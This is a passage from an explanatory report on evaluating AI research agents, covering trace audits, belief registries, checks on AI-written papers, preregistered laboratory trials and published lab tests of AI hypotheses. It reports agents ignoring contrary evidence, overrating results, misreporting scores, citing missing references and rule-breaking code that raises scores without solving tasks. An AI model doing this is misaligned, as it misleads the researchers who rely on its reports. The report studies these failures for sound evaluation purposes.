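The 68% figure is the share of traces in which an agent ignored at least one result, not the share of evidence ignored, so an agent that runs more tests has more chances to be counted. Claude made the most tool calls and performed best, yet it ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. The labelling rules also treat every tool response as evidence, which would include a message confirming that a file has saved. This may be why the rate was 82% on procedural tasks, where agents did well, and 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses, where they did worse. An evaluator should therefore look at which results an agent left unused instead of counting them.

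The labelling model may also have missed some links. It was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it read only 20 messages at a time, so evidence that the agent used much later could look ignored. Three experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels and links. However, they were checking labels the model had already assigned, which is a poor way to find links it had left out.

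The paper's figures also conflict. In the appendix, the text reports revision after contrary evidence in 4% of traces for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, while the table gives 41% and 21%. The headline figure of 26% is consistent with the table.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which models followed social biases without mentioning them in their reasoning, and adds that traces are usually too long for people to review. The tool calls and results in a trace are more trustworthy than the model's explanations if the software records them automatically and the agent can't edit the record.

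### Newer models

The models that Ríos-García and colleagues tested are now old. The closest comparison for newer models is *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which turned 119 existing traces into similar graphs. The traces came from agents working on engineering problems such as training language models and designing chips, and the agents' models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In this method, a claim earns credit only if an action the agent carried out produced evidence for it.

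On the language-model tasks, GPT-5.6 repaired or explained 43% of the ideas that evidence had contradicted, and GLM-5.2 did so for 67%. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 26%, which is a share of traces rather than of ideas. Opus 5 received no revision score and Fable 5 received a score for only one run, probably because their traces left out much of their reasoning.

Agents also overrated their own results. When they tried to speed up the training of a language model, only 16% of the experiments they called improvements beat the best earlier result in the same run, and in chip design only 29% did. On the training task, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports that agents working on open research questions similarly accepted results despite contradictory evidence and kept trusting checks that covered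 only part of the original plan. So newer models still mishandle evidence, but these studies do not show whether they do so less often than older ones.

### Making an agent record its beliefs

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), which is meant to make an agent's reasoning easier to follow while it works. The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with the probability it assigns to it, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. If the agent cannot test a hypothesis further, it shelves the hypothesis and gives a reason. The registry keeps a record of every change.

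In one run, the agent gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.35, then lowered it to 0.16 after a test and marked it as refuted. An evaluator can check this step with Bayes' rule, which relates a change in belief to the strength of the evidence. The odds, p/(1 − p), fell from 0.54 to 0.19. This drop is correct if the test result was about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. An evaluator who thinks the evidence was weaker than that can dispute the verdict.

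Takahara and Mizoguchi tested HEP on questions about why a machine-learning model of atomic forces favours certain crystal structures. They compared it with an ordinary planning agent that used the same language model (GPT-5.5) and computing tools, with three runs each. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent using HEP updated its beliefs after evidence 78% of the time.

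Part of this difference comes from the design, because the planning agent had no registry for recording beliefs. The comparison also covers only what the agents recorded, not the accuracy of their conclusions. EvoBelief, which keeps a similar record, raised completion rates in DiscoveryWorld, but its law-fitting component may account for some of the gain. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes another such system, which also uses the record to find directions the agent has not yet explored.

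An agent can keep an explicit record and still not test its hypotheses severely. Every hypothesis that the HEP agent initially rated above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well or may not have tested them hard enough. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones had an average initial rating of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. An evaluator with limited time should therefore start by checking the tests of the hypotheses that the agent initially rated highest.

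### What developers release

A finished report can hide most of these problems. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, which makes a method look better than it is. The researchers then asked a language model to detect this and three other faults. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when also given the logs and code.

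Developers often release an agent's code but not its execution traces, the records of what happened when they ran it. Ding and colleagues found that developers had released code for 83% of the 24 systems studied and prompts for 71%, but traces or random seeds for only 38%. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so they can be repeated. If the company behind the language model has since updated it, the seed may not be enough to repeat an agent's run, and the trace is then the only way to see what happened. Developers had released seeds or traces for one of the five systems in the sample that were closest to laboratory science.

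Developers more often disclosed how they chose the result they reported (67%) and at least one point at which a person was involved (88%). The 67% figure is less certain because the two coders agreed on only 60% of the systems they both checked. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs.

A developer needs to explain what people did, not just disclose that they were involved. In the project behind *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, agents attempted four machine-learning studies, and three failed. The team described the work on the fourth, which a conference accepted, as 95% autonomous. But people had selected the idea, given the agents further instructions during the work and toned down exaggerated claims in the paper. Anyone judging the agents' ability to choose a problem or assess their own results would need these details.

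### Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit

Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, set out a two-part standard for research by AI. Every claim should have a recorded link to its evidence, and the evidence should support the claim. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, turned part of this standard into four checks on finished papers:

- Rerun the submitted code and compare its score with the one in the paper.
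- Inspect the code for ways of raising the score without solving the problem.
- Look up every reference in databases of published papers.
- Compare the method in the paper with the method in the code.

These checks covered 75 papers on five problems in computer systems, written by five AI systems that all used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score check excluded one problem because its scores depend on the speed of the computer.

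| System | Score matched | Broke the task's rules | References not found | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

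One paper by AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39, but its chosen solution had scored 22.79. The better score came from a different experiment. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the score from rerunning its code, but the code lacked most of the algorithm the paper described. An evaluator who only reran the code would have missed this.

Not every failure was a false claim; some AutoResearchClaw programs crashed because files were missing. Meng and colleagues attribute most of AI Scientist v2's rule violations to a poor fit between that system and the tasks. They designed both the audit and ScientistOne. ScientistOne checks its own claims in similar ways before finishing a paper, so its lead is not surprising.

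The audit also missed violations that Meng and colleagues themselves found. Programs from three systems, including ScientistOne, rearranged columns of data in a way that raised the score without solving the problem. A language model judged each program five times, and a majority vote decided the result. Only AI-Researcher's program received enough votes to count as a violation. ScientistOne's program received one vote, so the table lists zero violations for ScientistOne even though its program committed one.

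The reference check confirms only that a paper exists, not that it supports the claim. Checking a result is also easier in computer science, where it can be done by rerunning code, than in biology, where it may require repeating an experiment. Meng and colleagues have not yet built checks for laboratory work. For a drug-disease pair, the audit could reveal an invented reference or an analysis that does not match its description, but it could not detect a faulty measurement in the original patient records.

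### Checklist of records

An evaluator can't read 400 long traces closely, but could request these records for every pair that might go to the laboratory.

| Record | Error it would expose | Example from the drug search |
|---|---|---|
| Code and the exact data it used | The described method is not the one that ran | The report describes an adjustment for age that the code does not make |
| Random seeds and results from repeated runs | The result depends on one lucky run | The benefit disappears in four of five reruns |
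| Full trace, including tool results | The agent ignored or contradicted its evidence | The agent found a failed trial and did not mention it |
| Dated hypotheses and probabilities | The agent changed its prediction to fit the result | The pair first predicted less inflammation, then less scarring |
| Number of attempts, including failures | The finding is one of many tries | The agent ran 30 analyses and reported one |
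| Rule for choosing the reported result | The developer or agent picked the best score | The report gives the hospital with the largest benefit |
| Prompts and human interventions | A person supplied the idea or steered the conclusion | A researcher told the agent to find support for the drug |
| References with the supporting passages | The source does not exist or does not support the claim | The cited paper tested a different drug |
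| Results from altered data | The answer came from memory, not from the data | The agent still recommends the drug after the evaluator swaps the patients' outcomes |

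## Designing a laboratory trial of an agent's hypotheses

A laboratory trial can settle whether the agent's hypotheses are true for the drug-disease pairs it tests. The checks described so far cannot, because none involves a new physical experiment. With the right design, a trial can also estimate what share of all the agent's hypotheses hold and whether another source of hypotheses would have done better. The laboratory has to make most of the design decisions before the first result arrives, because anyone who has seen some results can choose a pass mark, a comparison or a subset of pairs that makes the agent look good.

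### Freezing the agent

The developers first fix the agent's configuration, run the agent, and give a dated copy of its 400 pairs to someone outside the team. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists what a fixed configuration should specify: the exact version of the model, the full wording of every prompt, the settings that control randomness, the limits on computing and retries, and the documents the agent can search. Vaccaro wrote the list for behavioural studies of AI agents, such as economic games, but all of these details can also change a scientific agent's proposals.

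A company may also update a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends keeping complete logs. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) suspect that such an update changed the language model behind BioDiscoveryAgent, the agent that chooses genes in replayed experiments. When they reran the agent with its public code, it found an average of 32 relevant genes on one dataset, while its developers had reported about 61. The gaps on the other datasets were smaller.

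### Preregistering the trial

The laboratory then preregisters the trial by publishing a dated plan before it runs any tests. Psychologists adopted this practice after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro recounts that in a 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

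Agents make it easier to search for a favourable result, because another run may cost only pennies. Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate towards it. In 2,430 versions of one experiment on language models, the result ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, depending on choices such as the model and the prompt. A researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by reporting only a few versions.

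A plan for the drug trial might include these entries.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Prediction for each pair | The drug lowers collagen in human liver cells by at least 25% at a stated dose |
| Rule for a pass | The average of three dishes reaches that figure, and no more than 10% of the cells die |
| Rule for an unusable test | The laboratory repeats a plate if a drug known to work fails on it |
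| Main comparison | The agent's hit rate against that of specialists |
| Number of tests | 40, with no early stopping |
| Earlier runs | How often the developers ran the agent on this task, and why they kept this list |

The plan should also cover proposals that the laboratory cannot test. The gene-selection benchmark in *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) counts an invented gene name against the agent, but not a real gene that the original laboratory never measured. By the same rule, a nonexistent drug would count as a failed test, but a drug that is out of stock at the supplier would not.

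Naming one main comparison in advance matters because trials usually measure several things. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 could improve a program that predicts how mutations affect a protein. The main comparison, which they had named in advance, was whether Claude's changes improved the program's ranking of unseen mutations more than random changes did. The difference was −0.008 on a transformed correlation scale, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to 0.018, so they found no advantage. Claude was clearly ahead on a secondary measure, the number of the best mutations that appeared among the program's top picks. If the main comparison had not been fixed beforehand, a less careful team could have presented this second result as the main finding.

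Zeng and Luo had also decided in advance to call the two methods equivalent only if the data ruled out a gap larger than 0.02 in either direction. The interval was too wide for that, so they did not conclude that Claude was better or that the two methods were equivalent. A laboratory that hopes to show that an agent is as good as its specialists should also set a margin in advance.

A developer could still run the agent 50 times, choose the most promising list and register only that one. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to disclose their trial runs as well. Zeng and Luo, for example, report that they chose how to divide their data after a pilot on four datasets, redesigned one comparison method after seeing partial results, and discarded an earlier set of runs because of a programming error. A dishonest developer could omit these details, so it would be safer for an outsider to run the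 frozen agent and register whatever it produces.

Vaccaro acknowledges that preregistration can commit researchers to an analysis they later realise was a poor choice. They can still change it if they disclose and explain the change. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites Sarafoglou and colleagues, who found that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful but that researchers recommend it overall. The extra work is easier to justify for a laboratory trial than for a quick computer experiment, since the laboratory may not be able to afford a second attempt.

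### A central registry for AI-generated hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues propose a shared, machine-readable repository where AI scientists would have to register every hypothesis before any simulation or automated laboratory test. Registration is extra work for people, but an agent's software could do it automatically, so skipping it would have to be deliberate. If an agent's developers announced one successful drug, a reader could look up the other 399 pairs on the list.

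The registry could also collect failures, which journals rarely publish. Bisht and colleagues cite two studies to show their value. Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues trained models to predict the outcomes of chemical reactions. When they made the training data favour successes as much as the published record does, the correlation between predicted and real outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49. Toniato and colleagues found that training a model on 22 successful reactions raised its accuracy from 52.9% to 54.9%, while training on those reactions and 748 failed ones raised it to 58.6%. But with 220 successes, training without the failures worked better. The failed reactions were also artificial examples, so the study is only indirect evidence for collecting real ones.

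Bisht and colleagues admit that it would be hard to get laboratories to agree on a registry and comply with it. Companies have reason to refuse, because a public entry could reveal a drug before they have patented it. Sealed entries, dated when they are filed and opened later, would reduce that problem, but nobody could learn from the failures until the entries were opened. An agent could also register thousands of vague hypotheses, and its developers could later point to the few that came true, so the registry would need to require specific predictions and show how many each agent had made.

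Automatic registration also doesn't guarantee that anyone will report the result. A simulation can return its result to the registry by itself, but someone has to enter the outcome of most laboratory tests, and there is little reward for recording a failure. Funders could make part of a grant depend on reporting the outcome.

### Choosing which pairs to test

To learn about all 400 pairs, the laboratory should draw its 40 at random. If six pass, the hit rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%, so about 24 to 120 of the 400 pairs might pass.

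Even if none of the 40 tested pairs passes, some of the others might. If a share p of all pairs would pass, the chance that 40 randomly chosen pairs all fail is roughly (1 − p)^40, which falls to 5% when p is about 7%. The laboratory could therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 28 of the 400 pairs would pass.

A laboratory that mainly wants a treatment would sensibly test the agent's 40 highest-ranked pairs, but this measures only how good the top of the list is. In the earlier example, 20 of the 400 pairs would pass, and a fairly good ranking put six of them in the top 40, so the hit rate would again be 15%. Applying that rate to the other 360 pairs would predict 54 more successes, when only 14 remain. The trial also couldn't show that the ranking had helped, because it wouldn't measure how often the lower-ranked pairs pass.

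The laboratory can pursue both aims by testing the top 20 pairs and another 20 drawn at random from the remaining 380. If four of the top 20 and one of the random 20 pass, the estimate for the whole list is 4 + 380 × 1/20 = 23 pairs, or just under 6%. This estimate is very rough because the one random success accounts for 19 of the 23 pairs.

### Adding comparison arms

A hit rate of 15% would be impressive if specialists managed 5% but disappointing if they managed 40%. The laboratory therefore needs to test comparison arms in the same way as the agent's pairs.

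| Source of the pairs | What a comparison with the agent's random sample shows |
|---|---|
| The agent's own top-ranked pairs | Whether its ranking is useful |
| Specialists | Whether its proposals are better than those of people in the field |
| A simple algorithm | Whether the job needs a language model at all |
| Drugs and diseases matched at random | Whether its proposals are better than chance |

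The specialists should have the same list of available drugs and the same literature as the agent, and write their pairs in the same format. They should propose their own pairs, because if they only chose from the agent's 400, the trial would test only their ability to rank and the agent would get credit for every idea. If two sources propose the same pair, one test can count for both.

The algorithm can be very simple. Edwards and colleagues include one based on how often each gene was a hit in past experiments. A drug version could favour drugs that have passed many earlier screens. If the agent does no better than this, its explanations of enzymes and pathways are not improving its choice of drugs.

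It is also useful to compare the agent with a stripped-down version of itself. The agent in *The Little Scientist* (2026) writes code and states a hypothesis about why each change should help. One version also had to fill in a worksheet comparing the latest result with its earlier statements. With the worksheet, its work looked more coherent, but its measured results were worse than those of a minimal loop.

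### How many tests a comparison needs

If two sources have hit rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tests needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For hit rates of 15% and 5%, the formula gives 137 tests per arm, and a slightly more exact version gives about 140. Two arms would need about 280 tests, seven times as many as the laboratory can run.

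If the laboratory split its 40 tests equally between the agent and the specialists, it would expect three passes in one set of 20 and one in the other. It would detect that difference less than a fifth of the time. A trial of this size can reliably detect only large differences, such as pass rates of 50% and 10%. Splitting the tests among four or five arms would make differences even harder to detect, so a small laboratory should choose the comparison that matters most to it. It could also recruit other laboratories to run the same plan, or use a cheaper test on more pairs.

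### Blinding the experimenters

Someone outside the experiment should put the drugs and the drug-free controls in vials marked only with code numbers, so that the technicians who treat the cells and measure the collagen can't tell which vials are controls or which source proposed each drug. This matters most when the technicians must use judgement, such as when deciding whether a dish looks contaminated or whether to repeat a strange reading. If they repeat only the agent's disappointing results, its hit rate will rise even if the measuring equipment is unbiased.

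The laboratory should also mix the arms on every plate and every day. Cells near the edge of a plate can dry out faster, and one batch of cells may respond more than another. If all the agent's drugs went on Monday's plates and all the specialists' drugs on Tuesday's, the team could mistake a difference between the batches for a difference between the sources. Each plate also needs untreated cells and a drug known to work, so that the team can recognise a failed experiment before anyone reveals the codes.

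### Repeating positive results

The example so far has included no test errors, but real tests miss some effective drugs and pass some useless ones. Suppose that 5% of the hypotheses are true, and that the test detects 80% of the true ones (its sensitivity) and passes 5% of the false ones (its false-positive rate). If the laboratory could test all 400 pairs, it would expect these numbers.

| Stage | True pairs | False pairs | Share that are true |
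|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| Passed the first test | 16 | 19 | 46% |
| Also passed an independent repeat | 12.8 | 0.95 | 93% |

In general, if π is the share of hypotheses that are true, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the chance that a positive result is true is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

A single positive result is more likely to be wrong than right in this example, because so few pairs are true. Repeating the test removes nearly all the false positives and takes little extra work, since only the 35 pairs that passed need it. But it also rejects about three more true pairs.

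The 93% figure depends on the two tests' errors being independent. Three dishes from one batch of cells aren't independent repeats, because they share any fault in the batch. A new batch and a different technician help, and a different laboratory with a different way of measuring collagen is better. Suppose half of the 19 false positives are drugs that interfere with the dye that marks collagen. These drugs would pass the same test every time, and the chance that a twice-confirmed pair is true would be only 56%.

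Test errors also make it harder to compare sources. If 15% of the agent's hypotheses and 5% of the specialists' are true, their pass rates on a single test would be about 16% and 9%. The laboratory would need about 300 tests per arm to distinguish these rates, compared with 140 if the test made no errors. If it counted only pairs that passed twice, it would need about 240 pairs per arm, plus the repeat tests.

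### Reporting every result

The trial report should account for all 40 pairs, including those that failed and those that the laboratory could not test, and list every departure from the plan. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial of AI feedback on manuscripts in which the researchers commit to reporting protocol deviations, unresolved disagreements and adverse findings. They also set the rules for missing data in advance, which would stop a team from dropping an inconvenient test by calling it incomplete.

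If the developers entered several versions of the agent, the report should include the hit rate of each. Vaccaro points out that committing to three models and reporting all three provides much stronger evidence than trying six and reporting the three that worked.

### Correcting a proxy score for the whole list

The 40 random tests can also correct a proxy score that covers all 400 pairs. Suppose a model has given every pair a probability of passing, and the average is 0.40. Taken at face value, this means that 160 pairs would pass. In the random sample the average score is 0.41, but only six of the 40 pairs pass, so the average result is 0.15. The average error, which is the result minus the score, is −0.26. The corrected estimate for the whole list is

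mean score of all 400 + mean error in the sample = 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14

or about 56 pairs. This is slightly lower than the sample's own hit rate of 0.15, because the sample happened to contain pairs with slightly higher scores than the rest of the list.

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to other quantities, such as medians and the slopes of fitted lines, and proved that it gives valid confidence intervals even if the predictions are poor. They also cover the situation here, in which someone tests a random part of a fixed list. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

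(1 − n/N) × s²/n

where n is the 40 tested pairs, N is all 400, and s² is the variance of the errors in the sample. If the evaluator wants to know about everything the agent might propose, and not only this list, the 400 pairs are themselves a sample. In that case the usual formula is s²/n plus the variance of the scores divided by N, although it assumes that the tested pairs are separate from the N scored ones.

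The correction helps only if the errors vary less than the results do. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, show that with a poor predictor the plain method can be less precise than ignoring the scores altogether. They add a weight λ to control how much the scores count:

mean result in the sample + λ × (mean score of all 400 − mean score in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the correction above, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary hit rate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the scores are biased. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the drug example, assuming the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

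| Method | Scores correlate at 0.4 with results | Scores unrelated to results |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results alone (λ = 0) | ±10.5 points | ±10.5 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | ±9.8 points | ±12.0 points |
| Best weight | ±9.6 points | ±10.5 points |

A proxy score with a correlation of 0.4 therefore improves the estimate about as much as seven extra laboratory tests would. These margins are rough because only six pairs passed and because choosing λ from the same 40 results adds some error. Even so, they show that a modest proxy score can't replace many tests.

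The method also requires a random sample, because the average error among the top-ranked pairs might be quite different from the average error lower down. The laboratory can still test more high-ranked pairs if it chooses pairs with known probabilities and weights the results to correct for this. The method estimates how many pairs would pass, but not which ones.

### Closed-loop trials and equal budgets

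In a closed-loop trial, the developers still freeze the model, prompts and software, but the agent's memory changes as each batch of results arrives.

Every arm should get the same number of tests, in the same number of rounds, with the same starting data. Gupta and colleagues allowed five rounds of 128 genes or molecules, and Edwards and colleagues allowed ten rounds of 100 genes. The comparison should also account for computing time and human help. Zeng and Luo gave one comparison method about as much time as the language model took, and another version up to five times as much. If a scientist removes the agent's obviously bad choices before testing, someone should do the same for the other arms.

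The plan also needs a stopping rule, because a team that stops when its agent is ahead will often mistake luck for a real advantage. The simplest rule is to use the whole budget. A team that wants to check the results after every round can use e-values, which allow for repeated checks. The team can change direction during the trial if the plan specifies when. For example, the laboratory might switch to a higher dose if none of the first ten drugs has any measurable effect.

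A learning curve shows the total number of hits after each round. This total can never fall, so a rising curve doesn't show that the agent is learning. The number of new hits per round can also mislead, since an agent that starts with the most obvious candidates will find fewer hits later even if it learns well. Edwards and colleagues therefore divide the agent's hits by the number that random choice would find. Their best system, AssayLoop, combines a language model, which chooses the first three batches, with a smaller model trained on past experiments. It found 5.67 times as many hits as random choice, which shows that it chose well, but measuring how much earlier results helped it requires another control.

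### Withholding the feedback

To find out whether an agent learns from results, the evaluator can run a second copy that gets no results or altered ones.

| What the second copy receives | What it shows if the first copy does better |
|---|---|
| No results | Results improve the agent's choices |
| Real results attached to the wrong drugs | The agent uses the link between each drug and its result |
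| Only the first round's results | Later rounds of results add something |
| Correct results, one round late | Faster laboratory work would improve its choices |

Gupta and colleagues tested BioDiscoveryAgent with scrambled results, in which the same measurements were attached to the wrong genes. The table shows the average number of hits among 640 genes when the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They included no random arm, so the last column gives roughly how many hits random choice would find, calculated from the size of each dataset.

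| Dataset | True results | Scrambled results | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleukin-2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23 |
| Interferon-gamma | 78.8 | 79.4 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 33 |

The agent did about as well with false results as with true ones, so its lead over random choice must have come mostly from the model's prior knowledge of genes. On the Sanchez dataset it had no lead. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that simple statistical methods consistently beat the agents. Their results for two small open models fit this conclusion, with one narrow exception, but the agent with Claude found more hits than either simple method on three of the five datasets.

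Newer language models may make more use of results, but Edwards and colleagues call it an open question whether these models do so reliably, because recent studies disagree. The smaller model in AssayLoop is not a language model, and Edwards and colleagues trained it to use results by rewarding it only for hits beyond those it would have found without results. In one experiment, its fourth batch of 100 genes contained 11 hits when it received the earlier results and 7 when it did not.

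Zeng and Luo compared repeated feedback with a single recommendation from Claude Opus 5 after the first round. Repeated feedback changed the main score by −0.011, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.007. As they note, this doesn't prove the two are equal, but it makes a gain of more than about 0.007 unlikely. The model was adjusting a prediction program and its rule for choosing mutations, so the result may not carry over to an agent that names its own candidates. Still, it suggests that several rounds of feedback may add little to the first.

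Delayed feedback is probably closer to what most laboratories could offer. Zitnik and colleagues describe feedback from biomedical experiments as sparse, delayed and noisy. If an agent does just as well when results arrive a round late, the laboratory can start the next batch without waiting for the previous batch's results.

The drug laboratory would not have enough tests for a full version of this control. Forty tests in four rounds of ten might produce only two to six passes, and a second copy of the agent would need tests of its own. The laboratory would do better to run the control many times on recorded experiments first. During the real trial, it could also, without any extra laboratory tests, give a copy of the agent scrambled results before each round and ask which ten drugs it would test next. If the copy keeps choosing nine of the ten drugs that the agent chooses, the real results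 are having almost no effect on the agent's choices.

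## What laboratory tests of AI hypotheses have found

Published laboratory tests of AI-generated hypotheses are much smaller than the trial described above. The best-known projects each tested between three and about 20 candidates, and only one also tested candidates that a specialist had picked. An evaluator can still learn a lot by asking, for each project, who set the problem, who chose the hypotheses to test, what the laboratory measured, how many hypotheses failed, and whether the results went back to the system.

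### Adam and Eve

In 2004, Ross King and his colleagues linked reasoning software to a laboratory robot and had the combined system work out which genes yeast needs to make certain amino acids. The software kept a list of hypotheses that fitted the results so far and chose each experiment to distinguish between them. According to *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, this strategy did significantly better than choosing experiments at random.

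King's group then built Adam, which went into service at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes how Adam looked for the genes that code for "orphan" enzymes, which biologists know must exist in yeast but have not matched to a gene. Adam combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with a search for yeast genes similar to known genes in other organisms. It then tested its candidate genes in growth experiments.

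Its successor, Eve, searches for drugs by screening a library of compounds and confirming the hits. It then learns which chemical structures are associated with activity and uses this to choose more compounds to test. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eve's developers used econometric modelling to show that its choices outperform standard screening. That result depends partly on the costs and benefits assumed in the model.

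The hypotheses of these early systems were narrow because people had fixed their form in advance. But the 2004 study included a comparison with random choice, and most recent demonstrations do not.

### Eve with language models

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that an updated Eve was making discoveries about yeast with little human help. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a closed loop in which the system proposes questions, recommends experiments and refines its understanding. The paper behind the announcement, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), reports more mixed results. Nine hypotheses were tested, and the paper's results table shows that six of the nine predictions failed.

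The hypotheses came from a logic program and a statistical model, not from the language model. The logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and found 735 patterns, such as a group of mutant strains that tolerate lithium poorly. The statistical model then linked these patterns to amino acid levels that an earlier study had measured in mutant strains, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. One was that yeast with little arginine tolerates lithium poorly, so adding arginine should help.

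GPT-4o turned each hypothesis into an experiment by writing several plans, picking the best one and converting it into instructions for the robots. The robots grew the yeast for 20 hours with and without the supplement and the stressful chemical, and a mass spectrometer measured what had built up inside the cells. Each experiment included a negative control, an amino acid that the statistical model had not linked to the trait. People prepared the stock solutions, moved some plates and files by hand, and checked every plan for safety.

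| Supplement and stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Different from the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | Unclear | No |
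| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Unclear | No |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid (follow-up) | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline, formic acid (stored data) | Lower | Unclear | No |

The paper's text and table give opposite signs for glutamate and formic acid. The version above follows the text, but the prediction fails either way.

The first seven rows are the fairest test of the original hypotheses, because the last two came from a follow-up and from data already in the database. Five of the seven showed a clear effect, and two of those five were in the predicted direction, about as many as random guessing would get right.

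Each hypothesis claimed that the supplement builds up inside the cell and that this build-up changes the cell's resistance. Both claims held only for arginine and caffeine. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine without clearly building up, so Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that something the cell makes from glutamate is responsible. An evaluator who checked only growth would have concluded that the system's explanation was right as well as its prediction.

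Brunnsåker and colleagues also value some results that contradicted their predictions. Lysine, for example, protected yeast against concentrated sugar, the opposite of the hypothesized effect. This may be a useful finding, but it counts against the method that produced the hypothesis. A claim that a system "made discoveries" can therefore include results that count as misses in its hit rate.

The follow-up is the only case in which results led to a new hypothesis. A statistical model ranked the chemicals in yeast exposed to formic acid by how well they predicted growth. The team tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound it had available. Yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7% better than expected for each millimole of aminoadipate per litre. But both chemicals are highly toxic on their own. If each nearly stops growth, the two together cannot do much more damage, which can look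 like protection. The amount of aminoadipate inside the cells also fell when it should have risen.

The system had predicted that proline would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid. The team had already used proline as a control in the aminoadipate experiment, and the stored data showed no such effect, so they could give the hypothesis a low priority without running another experiment.

### Robin and dry macular degeneration

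FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, released a preprint on its AI system Robin in May 2025, and *Nature* published a revised paper a year later. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina engulfs and digests waste from the light-sensitive cells. This process, phagocytosis, works less well in patients with the disease.

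People gave Robin only the name of the disease. It read 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms with a laboratory test for each, and had a language model compare the proposals in pairs. Increasing phagocytosis ranked first. Robin then read about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drugs, which a language model also ranked.

The researchers treated a line of human retinal cells with drugs from the top of the list, added beads that glow once a cell has engulfed them, and measured the light from each cell. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the team chose beads because they were available. Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, processed the measurements.

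In the first round, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton (Rho kinase, or ROCK), increased phagocytosis. Other researchers had already shown this effect in retinal cells, so the result was more a confirmation that Robin could find relevant papers than a test of a new idea. Robin proposed more drugs after seeing the results, and the team tested ten. Ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, worked best.

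#### How many drugs and how large an effect

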